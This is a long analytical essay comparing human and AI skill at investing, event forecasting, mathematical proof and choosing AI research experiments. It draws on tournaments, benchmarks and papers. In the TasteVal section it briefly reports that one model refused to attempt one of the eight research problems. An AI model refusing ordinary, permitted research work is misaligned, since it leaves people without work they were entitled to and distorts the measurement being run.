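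In *Discussion of Mimicking Finance* (2025), the economist Jonathan Reuter questioned whether unpredictable trades are skilled ones. Managers may trade because investors add or withdraw money, which affects both their returns and how predictable they look. Reuter also noted that predicting a purchase differs from predicting its size and timing. It is also unclear, according to a critique he generated with ChatGPT, how much of the 71% comes from correct guesses of "no change".

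In the February 2026 version of the paper, the gap between the least and most predictable managers stays at about 0.8% a year after adjusting for common sources of risk. Predictability also still matters after allowing for how far a fund's holdings differ from its benchmark index. Neither check shows why some managers are harder to predict. That would take an event that changed how predictable managers were without changing their skill, and the study has none.

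## Forecasting one-off political and economic events

A particular election happens only once, whereas a company reports its earnings every year. Americans held twenty presidential elections between 1948 and 2024, while the parties, the media and the voting rules all changed. According to the small-sample formula, a rule with ten predictors fitted to all twenty would predict worse than guessing the average, even if the ideal weights could account for half the variation in results. A peace treaty between two particular countries may have no close precedent at all. We also have no theory that predicts who will win an election or sign a treaty. Economic conditions affect how people vote, for example, but nobody can calculate how much they will affect a candidate who has never run before.

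However, forecasters of such events get quick feedback, which investors lack. Someone who forecasts whether a government will fall by June will know the answer in June. Forecasting two hundred unrelated questions a year may teach them little about any one country, but they will find out how often their 90% predictions come true and how rarely things change before a deadline. Most tournament questions resolve within weeks or months, unlike the long-range political forecasts that Kahneman and Klein thought were close to worthless. Researchers can also give people and AI the same question before anyone knows the answer, which avoids the hindsight that weakens many of the start-up studies.

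The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in political forecasting in the 1980s. He noticed that highly qualified analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock collected experts' forecasts for about twenty years and found that the average expert did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. He then looked for people who could do better. His Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. Each year the project put the most accurate 2% into teams and called them superforecasters. A company called Good Judgment now sells their forecasts.

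### Scoring a probability

One outcome cannot show whether a 70% forecast was good, so forecasters need a score that they can average over many questions. The usual one is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

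The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), while one who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.25, the same as saying 50%. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so a low score on easy questions does not show much skill. A fair comparison needs either the same questions for everyone or an adjustment for difficulty.

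### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus gives people and AI the same questions in its FutureEval tournaments. The AI entrants are bots, programs that search for news about a question, pass what they find to one or more language models and submit a probability. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus had chosen for their track records and clear reasoning, forecast 99 of the same questions. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March.

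The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots could not see those forecasts and made their own in the last hour and a half, so they may have had slightly newer information than a professional who answered on the first day and did not update.

Metaculus then compared two teams of ten. It picked the bots that had done best on the questions that the professionals did not answer, so it could not choose them for their luck on the shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happened, the bots' head-to-head score was

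100 × ln(bot probability / professional probability)

Suppose the bots said 60% and the professionals 66%. If the event happened, the bots would score 100 × ln(60/66), or −9.5. If it did not, the formula would use the probabilities they gave to that outcome, 40% and 34%, and the bots would score 100 × ln(40/34), or +16.3. If the true probability was 66%, the bots would lose less than one point on average. They would have to say 58% to lose 1.25 points on average, and 35% to lose 20.

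The table shows the bots' average score in each tournament with professionals. The confidence interval is the range of true averages compatible with the results. The summer interval follows from the p-value that Wilson (2026) gives for that score in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
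| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The professionals won every time, but their last two leads are not statistically significant because both intervals include zero. If the teams had been equally good in spring, the professionals would still have led by 1.25 points or more about one time in four. In summer, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction about 94% of the time. These results don't prove that the teams were equal, since the professionals' true lead in spring could have been almost five points. Scores varied so much between questions that reliably detecting a true lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 shared questions, more than sixteen tournaments the size of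 the spring one.

The improvement from −20.0 to −1.25 is too large to be luck. The two teams' forecasts also became more alike, since the typical spread of scores from question to question fell from about 42 points to 18. Better models are part of the reason. The ten highest-placed independent bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. The software around the models also improved. Metaculus runs simple bots that all use the same short prompt, and the best of them fell from second place in the second quarter of 2025 to eighteenth in spring 2026.

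The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the average gap was small because many of the bots' wins were larger. This could happen if the professionals were more confident. For example, if they say 5% where the bots say 10%, they gain 5.4 points on the bots each time the event doesn't happen and lose 69 when it does. They would do better on most of the questions even if 10% was the better forecast.

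Individually, people did better than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. People also took the top two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, on 20 August, a bot led and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings.

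Adding more bots to a team does not always help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten. Averaging helped Goldberg's 29 psychologists, but it cannot remove mistakes that many weak bots share.

### Superforecasters and ForecastBench

The Metaculus professionals are skilled, but they are not the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compares superforecasters with AI on ForecastBench, a continuing test with 500 questions in each round. Half are data questions, which software generates from regularly updated records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which come from websites where people bet on or forecast events. Data questions suit a computer that can quickly look up a long history, while market questions are more often about one-off events.

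Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round of questions in July 2024, and AI systems have answered new rounds ever since. Because the questions differ, the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions that have been resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market price scored 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017. A negative adjusted score means the forecasts were more accurate than the market price.

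In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* contrasted two guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that superforecasters still led the overall ranking early in 2026.

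Some AI developers had already claimed parity after testing their systems on old questions. One system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. Metaculus, in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), distrusted such claims because of the same hindsight problem that affected the start-up studies. AIA Forecaster's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. Their live test covered only 64 markets, too few to tell whether the system or the market was more accurate.

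ForecastBench avoids this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test comparing the accuracy of the best system, from the company Cassi, with that of superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data fit equal accuracy well. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15, so a real difference is still possible. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast.

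Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each and gets forecasts from several models. Another model reviews their reasoning and makes the final forecast. If this forecast differs a lot from the market price, a model can revise it. In an earlier version, this last step improved the Brier score by almost 0.01.

### Is the comparison fair to people?

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead, objected within days in *Not So Fast* (2026), pointing out that AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts very little. They normally work in teams and revise as news arrives, and in the Good Judgment Project's experiments, teams consistently beat individuals.

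The difficulty adjustment is meant to make forecasts from different dates comparable, but the institute warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The human results in the market comparison also come from only 57 resolved questions in a single round. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December.

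The Metaculus tournaments avoid most of these problems. The professionals and the bots forecast the same questions during the same weeks, and the professionals could discuss them. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as showing that professionals led "by a large margin", which was true of the results published by then. The spring result, published on 2 September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), removed most of the support for that claim.

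ForecastBench may also be unfair to AI. A reader commenting on the institute's October 2025 post noted that the comparison was between a single model and the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This matters less for Cassi's system, because it combines several models.

Good Judgment also objected that many market questions are data questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics and climate records help a lot with these, and neither question resembles the unfamiliar, data-poor problems that governments bring to superforecasters. The objection also applies to the Metaculus tournaments, which asked about car deliveries and petrol prices.

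Superforecasters made similar points in a survey that the institute published in February. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports their view that repeatedly testing many AI systems gives one of them a good chance of passing the human score by luck. Luck could also raise the score of whichever system is in first place.

### Does anyone beat the market price?

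For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Because this price combines the judgments of everyone betting on the event, a system could score well by copying it. Good Judgment noted that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to test how much forecasters added beyond the market price. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since 527 tests would produce some apparent winners by chance.

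Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a significant lead over the market, with Brier scores better by 0.022 and 0.017. Either lead would be significant if it were the only one tested. Dominus argues that it is fair to test each on its own because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for leading a table based on many of the same forecasts.

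The test was also somewhat harsher than it sounds, because its baseline was the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one forecasters had seen. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they saw. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored higher than they would have by copying the older price.

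The institute runs its own basic models with and without the market price, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models could not search the news, so the result shows that general knowledge is of little use for predicting particular events without current information. It does not show how well a system that reads the news would do without the price.

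AI's success on market questions therefore depends partly on human judgment, since people set most of these prices. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Crowd forecasts are hard to improve on because they are mostly well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that a study of about one million resolved questions found this pattern across four platforms, although the forecasts were systematically biased in some important areas.

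The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 and compared it with the market and with superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dipped below 90% for a while. The cut came, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.006. The Federal Reserve meets eight times a year, so the test covered about fourteen decisions, too few to establish a small edge.

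### Which questions still favour people?

In the Metaculus results for spring 2026, the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions, such as the average petrol price in April, but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. These figures come from 27, 63 and 9 questions respectively, so they are only suggestive, but they fit Astral Codex Ten's guess in July that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else. Preseen's bot had recently beaten every human entrant in a Metaculus finance contest.

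If people have an advantage on political questions, it may come from judgment that is hard to put into numbers. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who now works with Preseen, used to think such judgment was essential, and in 2025 he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people. He has since changed his mind, and now thinks people often rely on judgment because the full analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour and support almost every step with base rates. For a question about Ethiopia, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the election board's website.

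Forecasters may be able to work around thin data by breaking a one-off event into questions that have some precedents. For a treaty, they can ask how often talks at this stage succeed, how often governments miss deadlines and how often a legislature rejects what its leader signs. People can do this, but it takes them much longer than AI systems. The method still depends on choosing the right comparisons, and de Neufville says that AI systems sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make.

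People probably still have an advantage on conditional questions, such as how a tax cut would affect unemployment or what would become of a company if it received an investment. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems much worse at these than at ordinary questions. In November 2026, experts at the institute were preparing a new test and believed that the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

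Causal questions are harder to score. If a party wins an election because the economy is bad, and the economy then stays bad, that does not show that electing the party did any harm. Nobody can rerun the election with a different winner. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. This shows them the true effect of the change, though only within the game.

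Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI specialists have done better than superforecasters on such questions in the past. General forecasters rely heavily on the fact that things usually change slowly, which misleads them when a field is speeding up. Someone who understands why progress is accelerating has a predictive theory, even if a rough one.

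The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and that skilled people are already close to that limit. Parity in 2026 fits their view, but we would also see parity if AI were about to overtake people. To tell the two apart, we will need to see whether the bots' scores level off near zero or become clearly positive.

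Tournaments provide little evidence about forecasts of rare events many years away. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they estimated 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, rejected the estimates because the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves. His reason may be sound, though he acknowledged that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they challenged his own views. A single outcome could not settle whether the forecasts were good, because an event with a 1% chance can still happen.

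## Whether deciding without data requires a human theory

A new kind of treaty has no base rate, so anyone who thinks one is likely must be reasoning from something other than past cases. Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that people can reason this way but AI cannot. They oppose Daniel Kahneman's 2018 advice to replace people with algorithms whenever possible.

### From belief to experiment

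A language model learns from text which words tend to appear together. Felin and Holweg estimate that an early-2024 model was trained on 13 trillion words or word fragments, which a person would need 164,000 years to read. A child hears only about 36.5 million words in its first five years, yet learns to speak. They infer that the child adds something the data lack, a capacity to form theories about the world and try them out.

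On the usual view of rationality, confidence should match the evidence. Felin and Holweg think AI cannot depart from this rule, because its outputs reflect patterns in past data. People, however, can hold beliefs that the evidence contradicts, a mismatch Felin and Holweg call data-belief asymmetry. Often the believer is wrong, as with conspiracy theories. Sometimes the belief is right, but nobody has collected the data that would support it.

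Such a belief is useful only if it leads to action. The believer works out what would have to be true for the belief to hold, which parts are in doubt, and what experiment would settle each one. The experiments produce data that nobody would otherwise have looked for. Felin and Holweg conclude that AI suits routine decisions and that people should keep the rare and important ones, but they qualify their claim that AI cannot copy human causal reasoning with "at least presently".

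### The evidence against flight

Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that a flying machine was impossible because no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and the heaviest ones struggled to take off. Otto Lilienthal, the German gliding pioneer, died in a crash in 1896. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of materials would make a flying machine possible. In October 1903 the scientist Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew that December.

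Wilbur had written that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". (The letter went to the engineer Octave Chanute in 1900, not to Langley in 1899 as Felin and Holweg say.) The brothers asked why each earlier attempt had failed, rather than counting the failures as evidence against flight, and divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at the weight of birds, but the Wrights watched how birds positioned their wings in a turn, and built a glider whose wings twisted to make it roll.

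Their work on lift shows how a theory tells an experimenter what to measure. Engineers of the time calculated lift as

lift = k × S × V² × C

where S is the wing's area, V is the airspeed, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air. In 1901 the Wrights' glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. The accepted value of k was 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour), and their measurements put it near 0.0033, which accounts for part of the shortfall. They then built a wind tunnel and compared many wing shapes, which was cheaper and safer than crashing full-sized gliders.

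### Did the Wrights need to defy the data?

Felin and Holweg write that no rational person updating on the evidence should have believed in powered flight. They overstate how bad the evidence was. Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides before he died in a crash, and in 1896 Langley's unmanned steam-powered model flew more than half a mile. Someone who weighed these facts alongside LeConte's argument from birds might have thought flight fairly likely within a few decades.

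An experimenter doesn't have to believe that an experiment will probably work. The Wrights' experiments up to the first flight cost them roughly $1,000. If a working aeroplane would have been worth $100,000 to them, a 2% chance of success was worth $2,000, twice what they spent. Felin and Holweg follow the philosopher Frank Ramsey in measuring belief by willingness to act, but that willingness also depends on what a person stands to gain or lose. Venture capitalists routinely fund companies that will probably fail because the possible returns are large enough, and an algorithm can make the same calculation.

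The arithmetic does not show which experiment to run, however. The Wrights needed their division of the problem and the formula for lift to choose their experiments. They already had a good part of a predictive theory and a wind tunnel that produced results the same day, while an investor choosing among founders has neither.

### Contrarian theories that failed

Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked the flight example "opportunistically". Langley and Lilienthal also believed in flight, studied it carefully and ran experiments. An account of what the Wrights did right has to identify something other than belief that these two lacked.

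Felin and Sako's *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* (2025) uses Airbnb in the same way. Experts dismissed the idea of strangers paying to stay in private homes, but the founders built a rating system to create trust. Founders whom experts rightly dismissed get less attention, so the example may not be representative.

At the 1.9% base rate, 95 of 5,000 new American companies succeed. Suppose half of the successes and a tenth of the failures began with an idea that most experts thought absurd. Such ideas are then five times as common among successes as among failures, yet about 48 of them succeed and about 490 fail. An investor who backed them all would be right about 9% of the time. That could still be profitable if the winners were large enough, but the investor would not know which absurd idea to back.

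Felin and Holweg concede that it is hard to distinguish a delusional belief from one that is ahead of its time. Felin and Sako offer one possible clue. They describe a study of start-up competitions by Luca Gius as finding that disagreement among the judges best predicted a company's eventual value. They take this as evidence for human judgment, on the grounds that AI lacks idiosyncratic opinions. But once the judges have given their scores, a simple formula can measure their disagreement. The formula would then make the prediction from information the judges supplied, much as Dawes recommended.

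### Whether AI only repeats what it has read

Felin and Holweg write that a language model cannot reason, generate new knowledge or solve new problems. Felin and Sako supported this with puzzles that models had failed. In one, the letters b and u had swapped places in the alphabet and the model had to continue a sequence. They also cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet created and kept off the internet so that models could not memorise the answers.

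This evidence is now out of date. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, in May 2025 (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to the organisation that runs the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Models also no longer learn only by imitating text. Developers now train them by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and some AI systems choose their own experiments.

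Mathematics provides a stronger counterexample. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. For bigger tables, both add up one product for every way of choosing exactly one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. A shortcut finds its determinant with fewer than 3,000 multiplications and divisions, but the best known method for the permanent of an n × n table takes about 2ⁿ steps.

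On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and a few hours later OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that no efficient shortcut exists for the permanent. Computer scientists write the result as VP ≠ VNP, where VP contains the families of formulas that are easy to compute in this sense and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's result as a minimum number of operations:

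2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c above zero

An efficient method would take at most n^k steps for some fixed k, and n^k equals 2^(k × log n). Because (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, the minimum exceeds every such n^k once the table is large enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and reaches the same conclusion.

People had failed to prove VP ≠ VNP for 47 years, so the models could not have copied the answer. Felin and Holweg might reply that the models combined existing tools. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), describes Anthropic's proof as using a variant of a known tool to split the problem into two cases. One case needs an argument about the rank of matrices, and the other needs diagonalization, an old technique that constructs an object differing from every item on a list. But the Wrights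 also combined existing work, since they had studied the records of Lilienthal, Chanute and others. Zhang's *Two Major AI Companies Publish Proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the Same Day* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thought the proofs went far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had.

Most specialists already believed that VP ≠ VNP, so these proofs do not show AI reaching a conclusion that experts at the time rejected. OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to that with another 2026 result, which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the number of steps needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. The refutation lowered Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP, the more famous and still unproved relative of VP ≠ VNP, from 97% to 95%.

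An AI proof of a third problem, the Unique Games Conjecture, contained a construction that surprised Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. Aaronson quotes her in *Shtetl-Optimized* as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow doesn't expect a person or a machine to prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime, and compares using language models on the problem to sending cavemen to the moon. He may be right that the necessary ideas are too far away. But in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and admits he did not imagine it would soon find proofs itself.

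### A proof can be checked at once

AI systems also fail at most of the hard problems they attempt. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI solved 372 major open problems in a single release in October, under 10% of those it had given its system. These failures do little harm in mathematics, because a system can generate thousands of proofs and use Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, to separate the correct ones from those that are plausible but wrong.

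A business theory has no such checker. Suppose 10 of 100 theories are sound, and a market test passes 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. Then 8 sound theories and 18 unsound ones pass, so 31% of those that pass are sound. A second independent test raises this to 64% but takes more time and money. Two tests of the same company are not really independent, though, because an enthusiastic founder can mislead customers in both.

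The Wrights' wind tunnel was more like the proof checker Lean than a market test, because it checked new ideas quickly and clearly. We can therefore learn little from the Wrights' aeroplane or AI's success in mathematics about whether a person or an AI can pick a start-up.

Founders can use Felin and Holweg's method more easily than investors, because they can act on the world as well as forecast it. A founder can list ten rooms for rent this week and see whether anyone books. An investor can only approximate this by investing a small sum and adding more if the company meets its first targets.

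### Teaching founders to test a theory

Felin and Holweg say that field experiments have validated their view of business decisions. In one of the earliest, reported in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups. Both received ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. One group also learned to build a framework to predict how the idea would perform, and to test its hypotheses rigorously. The other relied on its own intuitions about how to assess the idea.

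The researchers collected data 16 times over about a year. The founders who had learned to test a theory performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but they were no more likely to drop out during that period. Since both groups had learned to collect feedback, the difference probably came from having an explicit prediction to compare that feedback with.

In 2024, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues published a larger replication that combined four such trials with 759 firms. Trained founders were more likely to abandon their idea and tended to make a few major changes of strategy, while others made none or kept changing. The researchers think the training taught founders to question their own beliefs.

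These results support part of Felin and Holweg's argument, since founders did benefit from stating a causal theory and designing tests for it. The results fit less well with their praise for people who ignore unwelcome evidence, because the training made founders quicker to give up. A founder who abandons a bad idea early saves years of work, but the same habit might have ended Airbnb. The trials are too small to measure that risk, since even at the American base rate, 759 firms would include about 14 very large successes, split between two groups.

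The trials compared founders with other founders, so they do not show that the theory has to come from a person. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) examined this question in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*. Using material from a start-up accelerator and a competition, they found that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. But they compared the models with people's opinions of the plans, not with how the businesses turned out. A trial could settle the question by giving one group of founders theories and tests designed by an AI system, having a second group design their own, and following both long enough to see which companies grew.

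## How fast the human advantage is shrinking in each domain

AI has caught up with people much faster on some decisions than on others. For each decision, the table shows the conditions that people and AI faced and the latest result.

| Decision | Past cases | Variety | Wait for feedback | Information only the people had | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel investing | 623 companies, 51 with known returns | High | Five years or more | How founders answer questions in person | Algorithm earned 7.26% a year, the average angel 2.56%, a handful of angels 22.75% |
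| Venture capital | Tens of thousands of companies, few large successes | High | Five to twelve years | Meetings, references, details of the deal | Algorithm beat the median of 111 professionals on ten profiles |
| Judging founders from their careers | 9,000 profiles, 810 successes | High | About eight years | The product, the market, the founder in person | GPT-5's picks succeeded about 18% of the time, leading venture firms' 5.6% |
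| Choosing private funds | 395 to 1,402 funds | High | Ten to twelve years | How a manager handled past trouble | No direct contest |
| Company earnings | About 1.9 million forecasts | Moderate | Under a year | Talks with managers, fresh news | Analysts closer in all 45 markets |
| One-off events | Few or none for any one event | Very high | Weeks or months | Very little, since the news is public | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points, possibly by chance |

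People lead most clearly in earnings forecasts, where the algorithms had the most past cases, and are closest to losing on one-off events, some of which have no precedent. The differences in the information column explain these results better than the scarcity of data does. Ye's analysts could read company announcements and often had more recent financial accounts than the algorithms, while a bot can find news about an election as easily as a professional forecaster can.

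The table also mixes old and new AI. The angel investors competed against decision trees trained on data up to 2018, and Ye used the same kinds of algorithm for every year since 1985. The bots in the latest tournament ran on models from 2026. The human lead in earnings might be much smaller against a system that reads the news.

Measuring how fast an advantage is shrinking requires results from the same contest at two or more dates, and only earnings prediction and forecasting tournaments provide them. Wilson reports that the bots' score against the professionals rose from −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 to −0.26 in summer 2026, closing almost the whole gap in about a year. Ye's algorithms gained on analysts by about half a percentage point a year between 2016 and 2022. At that pace they would need more than fifty years to win half of the contests. The two rates measure different things,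 because the makers of the best bots kept switching to newer models, while Ye's figure mostly reflects the effect of better data on an old method.

### A measured rate in AI research

*TasteVal* (2026) measured how quickly AI is improving at another task with few precedents, deciding what experiment to run next. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training text for a language model, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen a solution. No theory predicts which idea will work best on such a problem.

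The AI under test chooses each experiment and describes it in words. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Each run can use 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor widely used to train AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts tried each problem with the same computing budget and coding AI, and the best attempt became the standard for that problem.

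The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the AI needed

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the AI's time to reach the same score, which is the final score of whichever side did worse. If the expert took 40 hours to reach that score and the AI took 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between problems and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, mostly in salary.

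Between 2023 and December 2025, the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). On that trend, AI matched the best experts less than four months before Opus 5.5 came out.

A second measure, the quality of the AI's final result relative to the expert's, gives a slower rate. It has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, without accelerating. AI is therefore reaching a given standard much sooner, but the quality it reaches by the end of the budget is rising at the old pace. Someone choosing a company or a fund gains little from reaching an expert's answer in half the time, so the slower rate is probably the better guide to such decisions.

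In the transcripts, people were still better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts began by repeating an experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments. Telling a real pattern from noise is also the main difficulty in learning from forty past investments. People had no clear advantage in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the AI's final entries with the published literature, and neither those nor the human entries contained an entirely new component.

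### What quick feedback contributes

Scoring an entry in *TasteVal* usually takes less than ten minutes, so a researcher can test an idea and use the result to choose the next one. If the quality of forty ideas is normally distributed, the best will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who can test all forty will find it, while one who has to choose by a judgment that correlates at 0.3 with quality will gain only about 0.65 standard deviations on average. An investor or an algorithm choosing among forty founders can't test them all first, so both have to rely on judgment.

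Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect by hiding the scores on four of the problems and withholding the data that researchers normally use to check their progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also understates the AI, because the experts had not worked under the same handicap. In almost every run, the models built their own test sets. This is possible in computing experiments, but an investor cannot build a substitute for data on how a company will do over the next eight years.

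Quick outcomes also let researchers check whether people or AI judged better. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether a model prefers the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers, but nobody runs the proposed experiments. Researchers agreed with the benchmark's 92 answers about 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The researchers' higher score shows better judgment only if the proposals they preferred were better, which is unknown.

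Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results, which is closer to what an investor does. The models had the results of at least two earlier experiments in the same run. Their errors have been falling steadily since GPT-4 Turbo. The best models' error is now about halfway between the error from naively guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the irreducible error, which Jaffe and Sherburn estimated by rerunning 24 of the experiments with different random starts. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of that gap by about October 2030. This progress is far slower than a doubling every three months.

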